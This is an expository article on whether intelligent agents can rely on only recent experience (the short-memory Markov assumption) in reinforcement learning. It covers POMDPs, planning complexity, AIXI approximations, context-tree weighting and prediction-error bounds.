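# Is It Realistic to Assume That Intelligent Agents Need Only Recent Experience in Unfamiliar Situations?

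## What does it mean to assume that an agent needs only recent experience?

In artificial intelligence, economics and the study of animal behaviour, an "agent" is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a rat, a robot or a chess program. An agent could in principle base each choice on everything it has ever observed. The short-memory Markov assumption is the claim that it would choose about as well using only its last few observations. The assumption is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied chains of random events in which each event depends only on the one before. It matters most in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards which actions to take. Several different claims go by this name, and whether the assumption is reasonable for an agent in an unfamiliar situation depends a good deal on which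 claim one has in mind.

### Histories, states and windows

The standard picture is a loop. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$, after which the environment produces the next observation. The *history* is the full record up to now:

$$h_t = o_1 a_1 o_2 a_2 \dots a_{t-1} o_t$$

*Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2008) also includes a reward at each step, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. It treats the agent as a function from histories to actions, and the environment as a function (possibly a random one) from histories and actions to observations. This general framework doesn't limit how far back a cause may lie, so the environment may respond today to something the agent did in its first minute.

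A *state* is a description of the present that makes the rest of the history irrelevant to predicting the future. That irrelevance is the *Markov property*. With $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, it reads:

$$\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots, s_1, a_1) = \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that the Markov property belongs to a particular model of a system, not to the system itself. The same robot can be Markov under a detailed description but not under a sparse one, so when the property fails, one can always try to restore it by including more information in the state.

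The repair always works if the state is the whole history, $s_t = h_t$. Every earlier state is then an opening portion of $h_t$, so the earlier states add no information to $h_t$, and the equation holds for any process. Hutter calls this choice "always sufficient but not very useful". The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, and no history ever recurs, so the agent never sees the same state twice and can't learn what tends to follow it. Assuming that the world is Markov therefore rules out nothing unless the history included in the state must be short.

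To make "short" precise, define the *window* of length $k$ as the last $k$ observations with the actions taken between them, $w_t = o_{t-k+1} a_{t-k+1} \dots a_{t-1} o_t$. A process is Markov of order $k$ if, for one fixed $k$ and at every step,

$$\Pr(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \Pr(o_{t+1} \mid w_t, a_t)$$

The *short-memory assumption* is the claim that a small, fixed-length window of recent experience serves an agent about as well as its full history. Boutilier and colleagues note that one can always turn an order-$k$ model into an ordinary Markov model by treating the window as the state, although this makes the set of states larger.

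Hutter gives a small example of what happens when the window is too short or too long. Each observation is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the reward is $r_t = 2o_{t-1} + o_t$. The last two observations determine the reward, while the latest alone leaves two possibilities (0 or 2 after a 0, 1 or 3 after a 1). Hutter scores each window length by the number of bits needed to record the resulting states and rewards. For 1,000 steps, his formulas give about 2,015 bits with no memory, 2,036 with one observation, 1,096 with two and 1,279 with three. The third observation does not improve the prediction, but it multiplies the number of probabilities the agent has to estimate, which also take bits to record.

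Besides keeping a window, an agent can shorten its history with a *summary*, a compact record $m_t$ that it updates at each step from the record's last value and the new data, $m_{t+1} = u(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists both methods as partial remedies for observations that fall short of a state. The agent can stack the most recent observations, or it can carry along the internal values of a recurrent neural network, which takes its own previous values as part of its next input. Littman, Sutton and Singh observe in *Predictive Representations of State* that a record updated this way can retain an event from arbitrarily long ago, whereas a window extends only as far back as its length. An agent that keeps a good summary therefore does not need the short-memory assumption, which concerns windows.

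### A moving ball and a hidden lamp

Suppose an agent watches a ball roll along a track at constant speed and receives one snapshot of its position, $x_t$, per step. One snapshot does not reveal where the ball will be next, since the same picture fits a ball on its way left and a ball on its way right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about a robot with a camera: two identical images may go with different velocities, and so with different next states after the same action. Two snapshots settle the matter. The velocity is $x_t - x_{t-1}$, so the next position is

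$$x_{t+1} = x_t + (x_t - x_{t-1}) = 2x_t - x_{t-1}$$

The process has order two, and Hutter uses this feature of classical physics as his example of a short window that is enough. The result depends on the agent knowing the rule. If the ball accelerates at a constant but unknown rate, the agent needs a third snapshot to calculate the acceleration. If the snapshots are noisy, two give a poor estimate of the velocity, and older ones become useful.

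Suppose a button toggles a lamp in another room. The lamp starts off, and the agent sees every press but never the lamp. From time to time, it must bet on whether the lamp is on. The agent can win every bet by remembering one bit, which it flips at each press. That bit is a summary in the sense above.

No window can do the same job. The example needs idle steps because, if a press came at every step, the lamp would alternate and an agent with a clock could predict it without any memory. For any window length $k$, suppose one past has an idle step and a single press followed by $k$ idle steps, and another has two presses followed by $k$ idle steps. The last $k$ observations are identical, but the lamp is on in one case and off in the other. Any rule that depends only on the window places the same bet in both cases, so it loses in one of them.

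A longer window does not gradually reduce the damage either. Suppose a press occurs with probability 0.1 at each step. The number of presses over $n$ steps is odd with probability $(1 - 0.8^n)/2$, which is already 0.494 for $n = 20$. Once twenty steps have dropped out of the window, the agent has almost no idea whether the lamp was on when the window began. It can count the presses since then, but it doesn't know the lamp's starting state, so a window of a thousand steps helps no more than a window of ten.

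The lamp is related to the even process, a well-studied random string of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. After an odd number of 1s in a row, the next symbol must be 1, but after an even number it can be either. Two states are enough to generate the string, but *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* explains that the process is not equivalent to a Markov chain of any finite order, because a long enough run of 1s hides where the block began. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) describes it as having finitely many states and infinite Markov order. A short window of recent symbols may therefore not be enough, even when the mechanism is simple.

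### The world, the model and the policy

With these examples in hand it is easier to separate three claims that people run together when they call something "Markov".

One is a claim about the world, that the observations follow an order-$k$ process. It is true of the rolling ball and false of the lamp.

The assumption can also be about the agent's model, which is whatever the agent uses to make predictions. An agent can fit an order-$k$ model to the lamp and predict from it, even though the model will be wrong.

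The remaining claim is about the agent's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it remembers. In *Finite-history-window Approach*, Kaelbling describes basing decisions on recent observations as one way to restore the Markov property. Her examples include Lin and Mitchell, who used a fixed-width window to learn a pole-balancing task, and McCallum, who got excellent results with variable-width windows in a complex driving simulation.

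The claim about the world is the strongest of these. If observations and rewards depend only on the window, and the agent knows how they depend on it, then a policy that uses only the window can do as well as one that uses the whole history. The converse does not hold. Suppose the agent with the hidden lamp is rewarded only for pressing the button whenever a bell rings. It needs only its latest observation, even though the lamp has no finite order.

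Earlier learning also complicates the phrase "only recent experience". A pole-balancing program may choose each push based on a few recent observations, but it learned the rule that connects those observations to a push from many earlier attempts. That rule, called its policy, acts as a long-term memory. An agent that has not yet learned its task cannot draw on such a memory.

### Hidden facts, unknown rules and merely rare events

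Two standard models differ in what the agent can observe. In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the agent observes the state at every step, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of what comes next. In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), such as the lamp problem, a state of this kind also exists, but the agent receives only incomplete or noisy information about it.

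An agent in a POMDP can keep a *belief state*, its probability distribution over the possible hidden states given its history. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_{s} b(s)\,\Pr(s', o \mid s, a)}{\sum_{s''}\sum_{s} b(s)\,\Pr(s'', o \mid s, a)}$$

In the office robot example from Boutilier and colleagues, mail arrives with probability 0.2 per step when the box is empty. The robot's sensor works only in the mailroom, where it reports mail with probability 0.92 if there is some and 0.05 if there is none. Three steps after emptying the box, the robot should assign a probability of $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$ to mail waiting. If it then checks, a report of mail raises this probability to 0.946, and a report of no mail lowers it to 0.074. The robot can then discard the details of every earlier check, because its current belief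 already includes all the relevant information from them. It can do this only because it knows the probabilities 0.2, 0.92 and 0.05.

An agent in new surroundings generally does not know such numbers. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) interprets the Markov assumption as saying that the world obeys general laws, so that an agent that knew the laws and the current state could predict the consequences of its actions, except for chance. It adds that in practice the agent has neither the laws nor the complete state. An *unfamiliar situation* is one whose rules or hidden facts the agent does not yet know. For example, a driver new to a country may not know the rule for who has the right of way at a roundabout, and a local driver who knows that rule may still not know the hidden fact that a bridge ahead is closed. In *Reinforcement Learning Beyond the Markov Property*, Abel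 and Herrmann (2025) draw a related distinction between planning, in which the agent computes the best policy from complete knowledge of the problem, and learning, in which it has to find a good policy by interaction.

A rare state of a known world, by contrast, poses no special problem for a short memory. A chess player may reach a position that nobody has ever had on a board before, but she knows the rules and can see the pieces. Hutter notes that against an opponent whose way of playing is fixed, a player needs only the current board. (Strictly, she must also remember whether the king has moved, since that affects the right to castle, though a few extra bits can store this.) If she faces a stranger whose habits she has yet to work out, however, the opening moves may contain evidence about how the stranger will play the endgame. A coin of unknown bias is the simplest such case, since the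 first toss is as informative about the bias as the latest.

### Three senses of "realistic"

Calling the short-memory assumption realistic may mean that it is true of the world, so that once an agent has a short window of recent experience, everything earlier adds no information about what comes next. Taken literally, this is a demanding standard, and a single hidden lamp is enough to violate it. Hutter, who is sympathetic to compact states, describes reality as partially observable, uncertain and unknown.

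It may instead mean that actual people, animals and AI systems rely mainly on recent experience. Experiments can test whether they do, and the answer could be yes even where they would do better to remember more.

Or it may mean that the assumption is *accurate enough to act on*. An engineer who knows that the world has no finite order may still want to know how much reward an agent loses by acting as if it had one. Hutter remarks that approximate predictions will have to do, and that what counts as a good approximation depends on the context: small details of an image don't matter to someone driving a car, but they matter a great deal to someone deciding whether a painting is an original or a copy.

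An example from Littman and colleagues shows how far this last sense can differ from literal truth. Five positions stand in a row. A "float" action moves the system one place left or right at random, and a "reset" action returns it to the right-hand end, giving a signal only if the system was already there. The chance of that signal depends on the number of floats since the last reset. It is 1 after none, 0.5 after one or two and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. No window of recent experience, however long, captures this chance exactly. But the chance, calculated from their set-up, is about 0.206 after twenty floats, so an agent that has lost track of a reset further back than that can predict 0.2 and be wrong by less than one percentage point. In the hidden-lamp example, an agent that forgot as much would have to guess.

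## How much computation does a short memory save?

An agent with 4 possible actions and 10 possible observations has 40 possible action-observation pairs at each step, so there are $40^{20}$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{32}$, possible histories after 20 steps. The last three steps have only $40^3 = 64{,}000$ possibilities, or 16,000 if the window starts with an observation, as defined above. A program can easily store the best action for each of 64,000 cases, but no computer could store one for each of $10^{32}$.

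The list can be somewhat shorter, because an agent with a fixed policy does not need to look up its own past actions. Its earlier observations already determine them. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) calculate that a written-out policy for $c$ possible observations and $n$ steps has $\sum_{i=1}^{n} c^i$ entries. With 10 possible observations and 20 steps, that is still about $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ entries.

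### How planning by state avoids repeated work

The number of cases matters most when the agent plans. To judge an action by brute force, it has to consider every observation that might follow, every action it might take next, and so on to the end of the plan. *Dynamic programming*, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, shortens this search by storing values by state. Let $V_n(s)$ be the most reward the agent can expect from state $s$ with $n$ steps left, and let $R(s,a)$ be the immediate reward. Starting from $V_0(s) = 0$, the agent computes

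$$V_n(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{n-1}(s') \Big]$$

It fills in the values for one remaining step, uses them to find the values for two, and continues in this way.

Suppose a robot makes 20 moves on a grid of 25 squares and can go in four directions each time. There are about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ sequences of moves, but many lead to the same square. For example, the robot reaches the same square by going left and then up as by going up and then left, and the best way to continue from there is the same. It therefore needs only one value for each combination of square and number of remaining moves, which makes 500 values, with four actions to compare for each. More generally, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) states that planning in an MDP takes on the order of $K^4$ operations when the numbers of states, actions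 and steps are all at most $K$.

Dynamic programming also works when the states are windows. With 64,000 windows, 4 actions, 10 possible next observations and 20 steps, it needs about 51 million operations, which take an ordinary computer a few seconds at most. It saves no computation when the state is the whole history, because different paths never lead to the same history. The advantage also shrinks quickly as the window grows. There are about 4 billion windows of six steps, and an agent that has to learn what follows each of them also needs far more data.

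### Why a short memory can leave planning hard

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if it is in the class P, which means that some method solves it in polynomial time: the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and PSPACE-hard is defined the same way. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard or PSPACE-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

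Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning is in P when the agent observes the state, but PSPACE-complete when it observes the state only partially. The agent in their problem already knows all the probabilities, so the difficulty comes from planning, not learning. Dobson and colleagues note that exact planning stays PSPACE-hard even if the rules never change and each hidden state always produces the same observation.

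Littman proved in 1994, and Mundhenk and colleagues in 2000, that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the agent acts on its current observation alone. Such a policy is a table with one entry per observation, so 10 observations need only 10 entries, but the number of possible tables grows quickly. There are about a million ways to assign 4 actions to 10 observations and about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ ways to assign them to 100.

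Lusena and colleagues sketch the proof, which turns a logic puzzle into a task for an agent. Given a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", the puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each letter satisfies every clause, which is a standard NP-hard problem. The agent goes through the clauses in order, seeing one letter at a time and answering "true" or "false". If the answer satisfies the clause, the agent moves to the next clause, and otherwise it moves to the next letter in the same clause. It fails if it runs out of letters in a clause, and it earns a reward of 1 if it completes the last clause. Every x looks the same, so an agent that uses only its current observation must give the same answer each time it sees one. Such an agent can earn the reward only if the puzzle has a solution, so finding its best policy also solves the puzzle.

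This walk would be trivial for an agent that counted its steps, because it would know which clause it had reached and could call x true in one clause and false in the next. In this example, the short memory makes the problem difficult.

Accepting a good policy instead of the best one does not help in the worst case either. Lusena and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the reward that the best current-observation policy would earn. Such a method cannot even guarantee doing as well as the average current-observation policy. The table below summarises the results for plans of limited length.

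| What the agent can use | Finding the best policy | Guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the best reward |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| The current observation | NP-hard | Not in polynomial time unless P = NP |
| The current observation and a clock | NP-hard | Not in polynomial time unless P = NP |
| The full history | PSPACE-hard | Not in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE |

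Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues' earlier *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (1997) covers many more variants, whose complexity ranges from logarithmic to exponential space. Letting the controller choose actions at random does not remove the hardness. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) shows that finding the best random mixture of actions is still NP-hard for a "blind" controller, which ignores its observations.

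A little extra memory can make good policies easier to find. In *My Brain is Full*, Lusena, Li and colleagues (2013) gave agents a small scratch memory and let search programs decide what to store in it. They ran three search methods 100 times each on ten small POMDPs. The searches were more likely to find an optimal policy when the agent had more memory than that policy required, although each search took longer.

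Planning with 64,000 windows took only 51 million operations because dynamic programming solves a different problem from the NP-hard one. It assumes that the window and the next action determine the probabilities of what comes next, so the windows can serve as the states of an MDP. The NP-hard problem, which doesn't include this assumption, is to find the best policy in a world with hidden states, where what follows a window may depend on how the agent got there. In the puzzle walk, for instance, the effect of answering "true" to x depends on the clause. An engineer could still estimate the average effect of each answer and run dynamic programming on the averages. This would produce a plan quickly, but it might not be the best plan available to an agent with that window.

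### AIXI, an ideal agent that uses its full history

At the opposite extreme is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined without regard to the cost of computation. In the notation of Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, where each action comes before its observation and reward, AIXI looks $m$ steps ahead and chooses

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} [r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m}] \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

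The last sum covers every computer program $q$ that, given the agent's actions, outputs exactly the observations and rewards in the history so far and in the imagined future. Each program is a hypothesis about how the world works. Its weight halves with each extra bit of length, $\ell(q)$, so a program that is 10 bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. The rest of the formula is an exhaustive search that averages over possible observations and picks the best action at every step.

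AIXI needs its full history because even an old observation may rule out a program as a model of the environment. With that history, it learns any computable environment. Veness and colleagues reproduce Hutter's result that the expected total of its squared prediction errors over its lifetime is at most $K \ln 2$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 693, so the average expected squared error per step approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

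No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general method can tell whether a given program will ever produce its next output. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI is not even "limit computable", meaning that no algorithm can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choice. A version that accepts slightly less than the best expected reward is limit computable, though the guesses may take arbitrarily long to settle.

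### Averaging over context trees

Veness and colleagues built a working agent by replacing both of AIXI's impossible parts. The agent considers only *prediction suffix trees* instead of all programs. Each tree uses a window of recent history whose length depends on the bits in it. The agent reads backwards from the latest bit until it reaches a leaf of the tree, which gives the probability that the next bit is 1. In one of their examples, if the latest bit is 1, the agent stops there, and the probability is 0.1. If the latest bit is 0, the agent also reads the bit before it, and the probability is 0.3 if that earlier bit is 1 and 0.5 if it is 0.

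The agent does not know which tree is right, so it averages over all trees up to some depth $D$. There are 5 trees of depth two or less, 677 of depth four or less and 458,330 of depth five or less. Each further level roughly squares the number. *Context-tree weighting*, a data-compression method that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, computes the exact average in time proportional to $D$, without visiting the trees one by one.

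It keeps one large tree in which every node stands for a context, such as "the latest bit was 0". Each node counts the zeros, $a$, and the ones, $b$, that have followed its context, and it predicts a 1 with probability

$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

Multiplying a node's successive predictions for the bits that actually came gives $P_{KT}$, the probability that the node assigned to its data. The method then combines the nodes from the bottom up. At the deepest level, $P_w = P_{KT}$, and everywhere else

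$$P_w^{n} = \tfrac{1}{2} P_{KT}^{n} + \tfrac{1}{2} P_w^{n0} P_w^{n1}$$

where $n0$ and $n1$ are the contexts that extend $n$ one bit further into the past. The two halves express even odds on whether looking further back is worthwhile.

For example, a tree of depth two uses the first two bits of the history 1001 only as context. That leaves two bits to predict, the 0 after "10" and the 1 after "00".

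| Context | Bits that followed | $P_{KT}$ | $P_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest bit 0, the one before it 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Latest bit 0, the one before it 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Latest bit 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 1/16 + 1/8 = 3/16 |
| Latest bit 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Any | 0, 1 | 1/8 | 1/16 + 3/32 = 5/32 |

The final 5/32 equals the weighted average over all five trees. The calculation has also raised the weight of trees that look two bits back after a 0 from 25 percent to 40 percent, because the earlier bit separates the case where a 0 came next from the case where a 1 did. If the pattern continues to 100100, the average predicts a 1 next with probability 0.52, whereas the overall count of zeros and ones would give 0.30.

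Each new bit changes only the nodes along one path, three in this example and $D+1$ in general. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), an earlier account of the method, adds that the tree gains nodes only for contexts that have occurred in the history, so in practice it has far fewer than $2^D$ nodes. The full agent uses a separate tree for each bit of its observations and rewards, and treats its actions as context. Its window is short, but the counts at the nodes come from all its experience, so early experience still affects its predictions.

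For planning, the agent replaces exhaustive search with simulated futures. It needed between 250 and 25,000 of them per decision to play near-optimally in the tests described below. In each simulation it chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat{V}(ha)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C \sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $\hat{V}(ha)$ is the average reward in earlier simulations that took action $a$ after history $h$, and $T$ counts simulations. All rewards lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the constant $C$ controls how much the agent explores. The square root is large for actions the agent has rarely tried. Once a simulation leaves the part of the search tree built so far, the agent acts at random until the planning limit and then updates its averages.

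### What the 2011 agent could do

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems without telling it the rules. The table lists the tree depths they used, converted from bits into steps of experience.

| Problem | Window, in steps | Steps of experience for near-optimal play | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 10.7 | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Cheese maze | 8.7 | 2,500 | 0.5 |
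| Tiger | 8.7 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended tiger | 7.4 | 50,000 | 12.6 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 24 | 25,000 | 0.3 |
| Noughts and crosses | 2.6 | 500,000 | 4.1 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 5.3 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5.3 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 |

The tiger problem shows why such windows can be enough. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85 percent of the time. Opening the door with the gold earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. After one report, opening the door that seems safe has an expected value of −6.5 points. After two reports that agree, the agent can be 97 percent sure which door is safe, and the value rises to about 6.7. A sensible rule is to listen until one door leads by two reports. The chance that eight reports never produce such a lead is only 0.4 percent,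 so a window of almost nine steps loses very little. The rule earns about 1.08 points per step, and the agent averaged 1.12 over a 5,000-step test, a difference small enough to be chance.

A harder test was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states, in which the agent sensed only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It also behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Its window in this game covered fewer than four steps, and in a corridor those steps may all look the same. Veness and colleagues did not test whether this caused the erratic behavior.

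They acknowledge that the agent performs poorly in any environment that a tree of limited depth can't predict well, and that it needs prohibitive amounts of experience if the tree has to be large. They think it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. They also prove that an agent of this general kind eventually earns close to the best possible average reward, but only in environments that are Markov of some fixed order, with unchanging rules and no irreversible mistakes. The proof assumes that the agent averages over a countable set of models, but their own agent's set is uncountable. They therefore claim only that the theorem supports the same conclusion about their agent, and they admit that this argument is not completely rigorous.

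### The dispute over finite-state models

In an online post, *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?*, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen argues that the saving from finite states is a minor convenience for building intelligent agents rather than an important idea. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities.) In his view, MDP methods help because an agent that has stored the value of a state need not evaluate the same continuation twice. But he expects a highly capable agent to succeed mainly because it "avoids searching much of the planning search space even once, certainly not twice". Such an agent would probably avoid repetition as well, without needing a finite-state model. He suggests treating the entire history as the state and assuming that the agent has clever shortcuts for planning.

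One respondent defends finite MDPs because they make proofs easier, especially proofs about *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. Some of the techniques carry over to continuous states. The respondent also proposes combining finite MDPs with an algorithm that learns which features of the history to use as the state. The resulting model would be approximate, but any practical agent has to work with approximate models. Another respondent reports that MDPs made it much quicker to find the central results about instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same intermediate steps.

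Cohen accepts that the proofs are easier but doubts that they address the hard part. He thinks regret guarantees are unrealistic for an AGI, because no action in the real world is fully reversible. The first respondent answers that some guarantees require only that some actions be approximately reversible, and that an algorithm that fails in the simple case is unlikely to be any good. Cohen also guesses that, under mild conditions, continuous MDPs are not much more powerful than finite ones. But the respondent points out that any POMDP becomes a continuous MDP if its belief states are used as the states, and that planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-hard.

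The agent that Veness and colleagues built lends some support to both sides. Its planner is close to what Cohen recommends. Each node of the search tree is a history, so the planner never merges two paths that end in the same window, and it keeps the search manageable by simulating only a tiny fraction of the possible futures. Short windows help the agent learn and predict, but they don't help it avoid repeated search. However, to prove their result about long-run reward, they treat windows as the states of a finite MDP and apply an earlier theorem, much as Cohen's first respondent would advise. Finite states seem to have helped more with analysing this agent than with making its planner fast.

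Cohen does not claim in the post that MDPs do harm. When a commenter asks whether he objects to the Markov property, he replies that the world is not a finite-state Markov process, and certainly not a fully observable one. He says that if he objected more strongly, it would be to the finite number of states, since treating the whole history as the state preserves the Markov property.

### Is ease of computation evidence?

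Planning with three-step windows takes about 51 million operations whether or not the world is Markov of order three, so the calculation's speed is not evidence either way.

Veness and colleagues show that if their set of trees contains a good model of the environment, the average over the trees will come to predict well. If the average keeps predicting badly, the set contains no good model, and the agent may need a longer window or a different kind of memory. Good predictions support the assumption that recent experience is enough, but only for the situations that produced them, and small benchmark problems that a program can solve on one workstation are not a representative sample of the world.

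A less direct argument is that people and animals manage well with limited brains, which suggests that methods requiring little computation work in the world they live in. Such methods may work, but they need not use a short window. The agent with the hidden lamp performs perfectly with one bit of memory, which is less than any window requires. Lusena and colleagues give another example, a maze devised by McCallum in which one bit is enough for an optimal policy.

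Dobson and colleagues describe a broader class of problems in which planning becomes easier even though the whole history may matter. They assume that a decoder can guess the hidden state from the current observation with at least a fixed chance of being right, whatever the state is. If that chance is one half, the probability that the decoder was wrong on all of the last seven steps is under 1 percent. The planner could ignore everything before the decoder's last correct guess if the time of that guess were known. It isn't, so the planner keeps a probability for each possible time, and older evidence can affect these probabilities. This compact record is enough to find a nearly optimal plan in quasipolynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential.

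Veness and colleagues cite an extension of context-tree weighting that removes its depth limit, but the time for each prediction may then grow in proportion to the length of the history. That would be a real burden for an agent that runs for millions of steps, but it would still take far less computation than a search through $10^{32}$ cases.

Ease of computation is therefore a reason to *use* the short-memory assumption, and the strength of that reason depends on what the agent loses. Let $V^*$ be the expected reward of the best policy that uses the full history, $V_k$ that of the best policy with a window of length $k$, and $\hat{V}_k$ that of the window policy the agent manages to find in the time it has. Its total loss is

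$$V^* - \hat{V}_k = (V^* - V_k) + (V_k - \hat{V}_k)$$

The agent loses $V^* - V_k$ by forgetting and $V_k - \hat{V}_k$ by planning imperfectly. A longer window never increases the loss from forgetting, but it often makes planning worse, because the agent has more cases to consider in the same time. An engineer who knows the short-memory assumption is false can still be right to adopt it, if it improves planning by more than the agent loses by forgetting.

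## When does ignoring the distant past cost little?

The loss from forgetting, $V^* - V_k$, depends on the agent's world. It is zero for the rolling ball once the window covers two snapshots, but it stays large for the hidden lamp however long the window is. Several theorems give conditions under which the loss is small. The simplest concerns an agent that only makes predictions.

### Each surprise reveals something about the past

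Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, measure how much the past matters by the *mutual information* between past and future, $I$. This is the number of bits that everything so far tells about everything to come, on average. They compare a forecaster who sees only the last $k$ observations with one who sees the entire past. Both know the probabilities that govern the source. If the full-history forecaster gives the next observation $x$ a probability of $p(x)$ and the window forecaster gives it $q(x)$, the window forecaster's error is

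$$\sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

bits. For a sense of scale, someone who treats a coin as fair when it lands heads 68 percent of the time makes an error of 0.1 bit. The theorem is that the window forecaster's average error is at most $I/k$.

One of their examples is a source that repeats the same string of 1,024 bits forever. The influence of the past never fades, because the position a million steps ago determines the position now. But a forecaster who knows the string but not the current position lacks only 10 bits of information, since $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$. Each new bit either rules out some of the remaining candidate positions or is one the forecaster predicts correctly, because all of those positions imply the same bit. If the string looks random, about 20 bits are usually enough to find the position, so a forecaster who remembers only the last 20 bits can predict almost perfectly.

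The general proof uses the same accounting. Take any stretch of $k$ steps that begins at time $\tau$, and let $P$ be everything before it. The chain rule for mutual information splits what $P$ tells about the future into one term per step:

$$I(P;\, o_\tau o_{\tau+1} \dots) = \sum_{t \ge \tau} I(P;\, o_t \mid o_\tau \dots o_{t-1})$$

The term for step $t$ is the number of bits that $o_t$ provides about $P$ beyond what earlier observations in the stretch provided. No term is negative, so the first $k$ terms add up to at most $I$. The window forecaster's expected error at step $t$ equals the information that $o_t$ provides about observations outside the window, given those inside it. Within the stretch, the window reaches back to $\tau$ or further, so this error cannot exceed the term for step $t$. The errors over the $k$ steps therefore total at most $I$ and average at most $I/k$.

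The bound is easiest to apply to a *hidden Markov model*, which is a POMDP without actions. By the Markov property, the information shared by past and future, $I$, is at most the number of bits needed to identify the current hidden state. For a model with 1,024 hidden states, $I$ is at most 10 bits, so a window of 100 observations keeps the average error to 0.1 bit or less.

Sharan and colleagues warn that a perfect forecaster may need far more memory than $I$. For some sources, the shortest adequate summary of the past is exponentially longer than $I$, even on average, which makes the theorem more surprising.

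### What a long window costs in data

A window of 100 sounds modest until one counts the cases. The table applies the theorem to binary data from the 1,024-state model.

| Window length | Guaranteed average error, in bits | Possible windows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.5 | about 1 million |
| 50 | 0.2 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 100 | 0.1 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |

The guarantee in the first row is worthless, because a forecaster who always gives 0 and 1 equal odds has an expected error of at most 1 bit anyway. The last row is useful only to a forecaster who knows what tends to follow each window. If the forecaster has to estimate this, the estimation error is added to $I/k$. The obvious method is to count what followed each window in the past, but at a billion observations per second, it would take about 40 trillion years to collect as many observations as there are windows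 of length 100. Some sources produce far fewer windows. The repeating string, for example, produces at most 1,024 different ones.

The difficulty comes entirely from having to learn the source from data. Jiang (2026) proves in *Memory Prediction Excess* that when the source is known, the best attainable accuracy never falls as the window grows.

Sharan and colleagues prove that counting works on a single long sequence from a hidden Markov model. The sequence must contain at least $d^{ck}$ observations, where $d$ is the number of possible observations and $c$ is a constant. The proof also requires the error parameter $\varepsilon$ to exceed $1/(\log n)^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of hidden states. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\log n$ would have to exceed 10,000, so this learning guarantee does not formally cover the 1,024-state example. For sources in general, even a very long sequence may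 not be enough, because the source may behave differently at different times.

A cleverer method might need less data. A binary model with 1,024 hidden states has only about a million parameters, and in principle a number of observations roughly proportional to that would be enough. Sharan and colleagues argue that no fast method can get by with so few observations in general. They describe a source that outputs random bits followed by several check bits. Each check bit indicates whether a secret selection of the earlier bits contains an odd number of 1s, except that the source occasionally flips the answer. A forecaster who has identified all but one member of a selection still does no better than chance on its check bit. Finding the selections is a problem called learning parity with noise, and the fastest known method takes only slightly less than exponential time.

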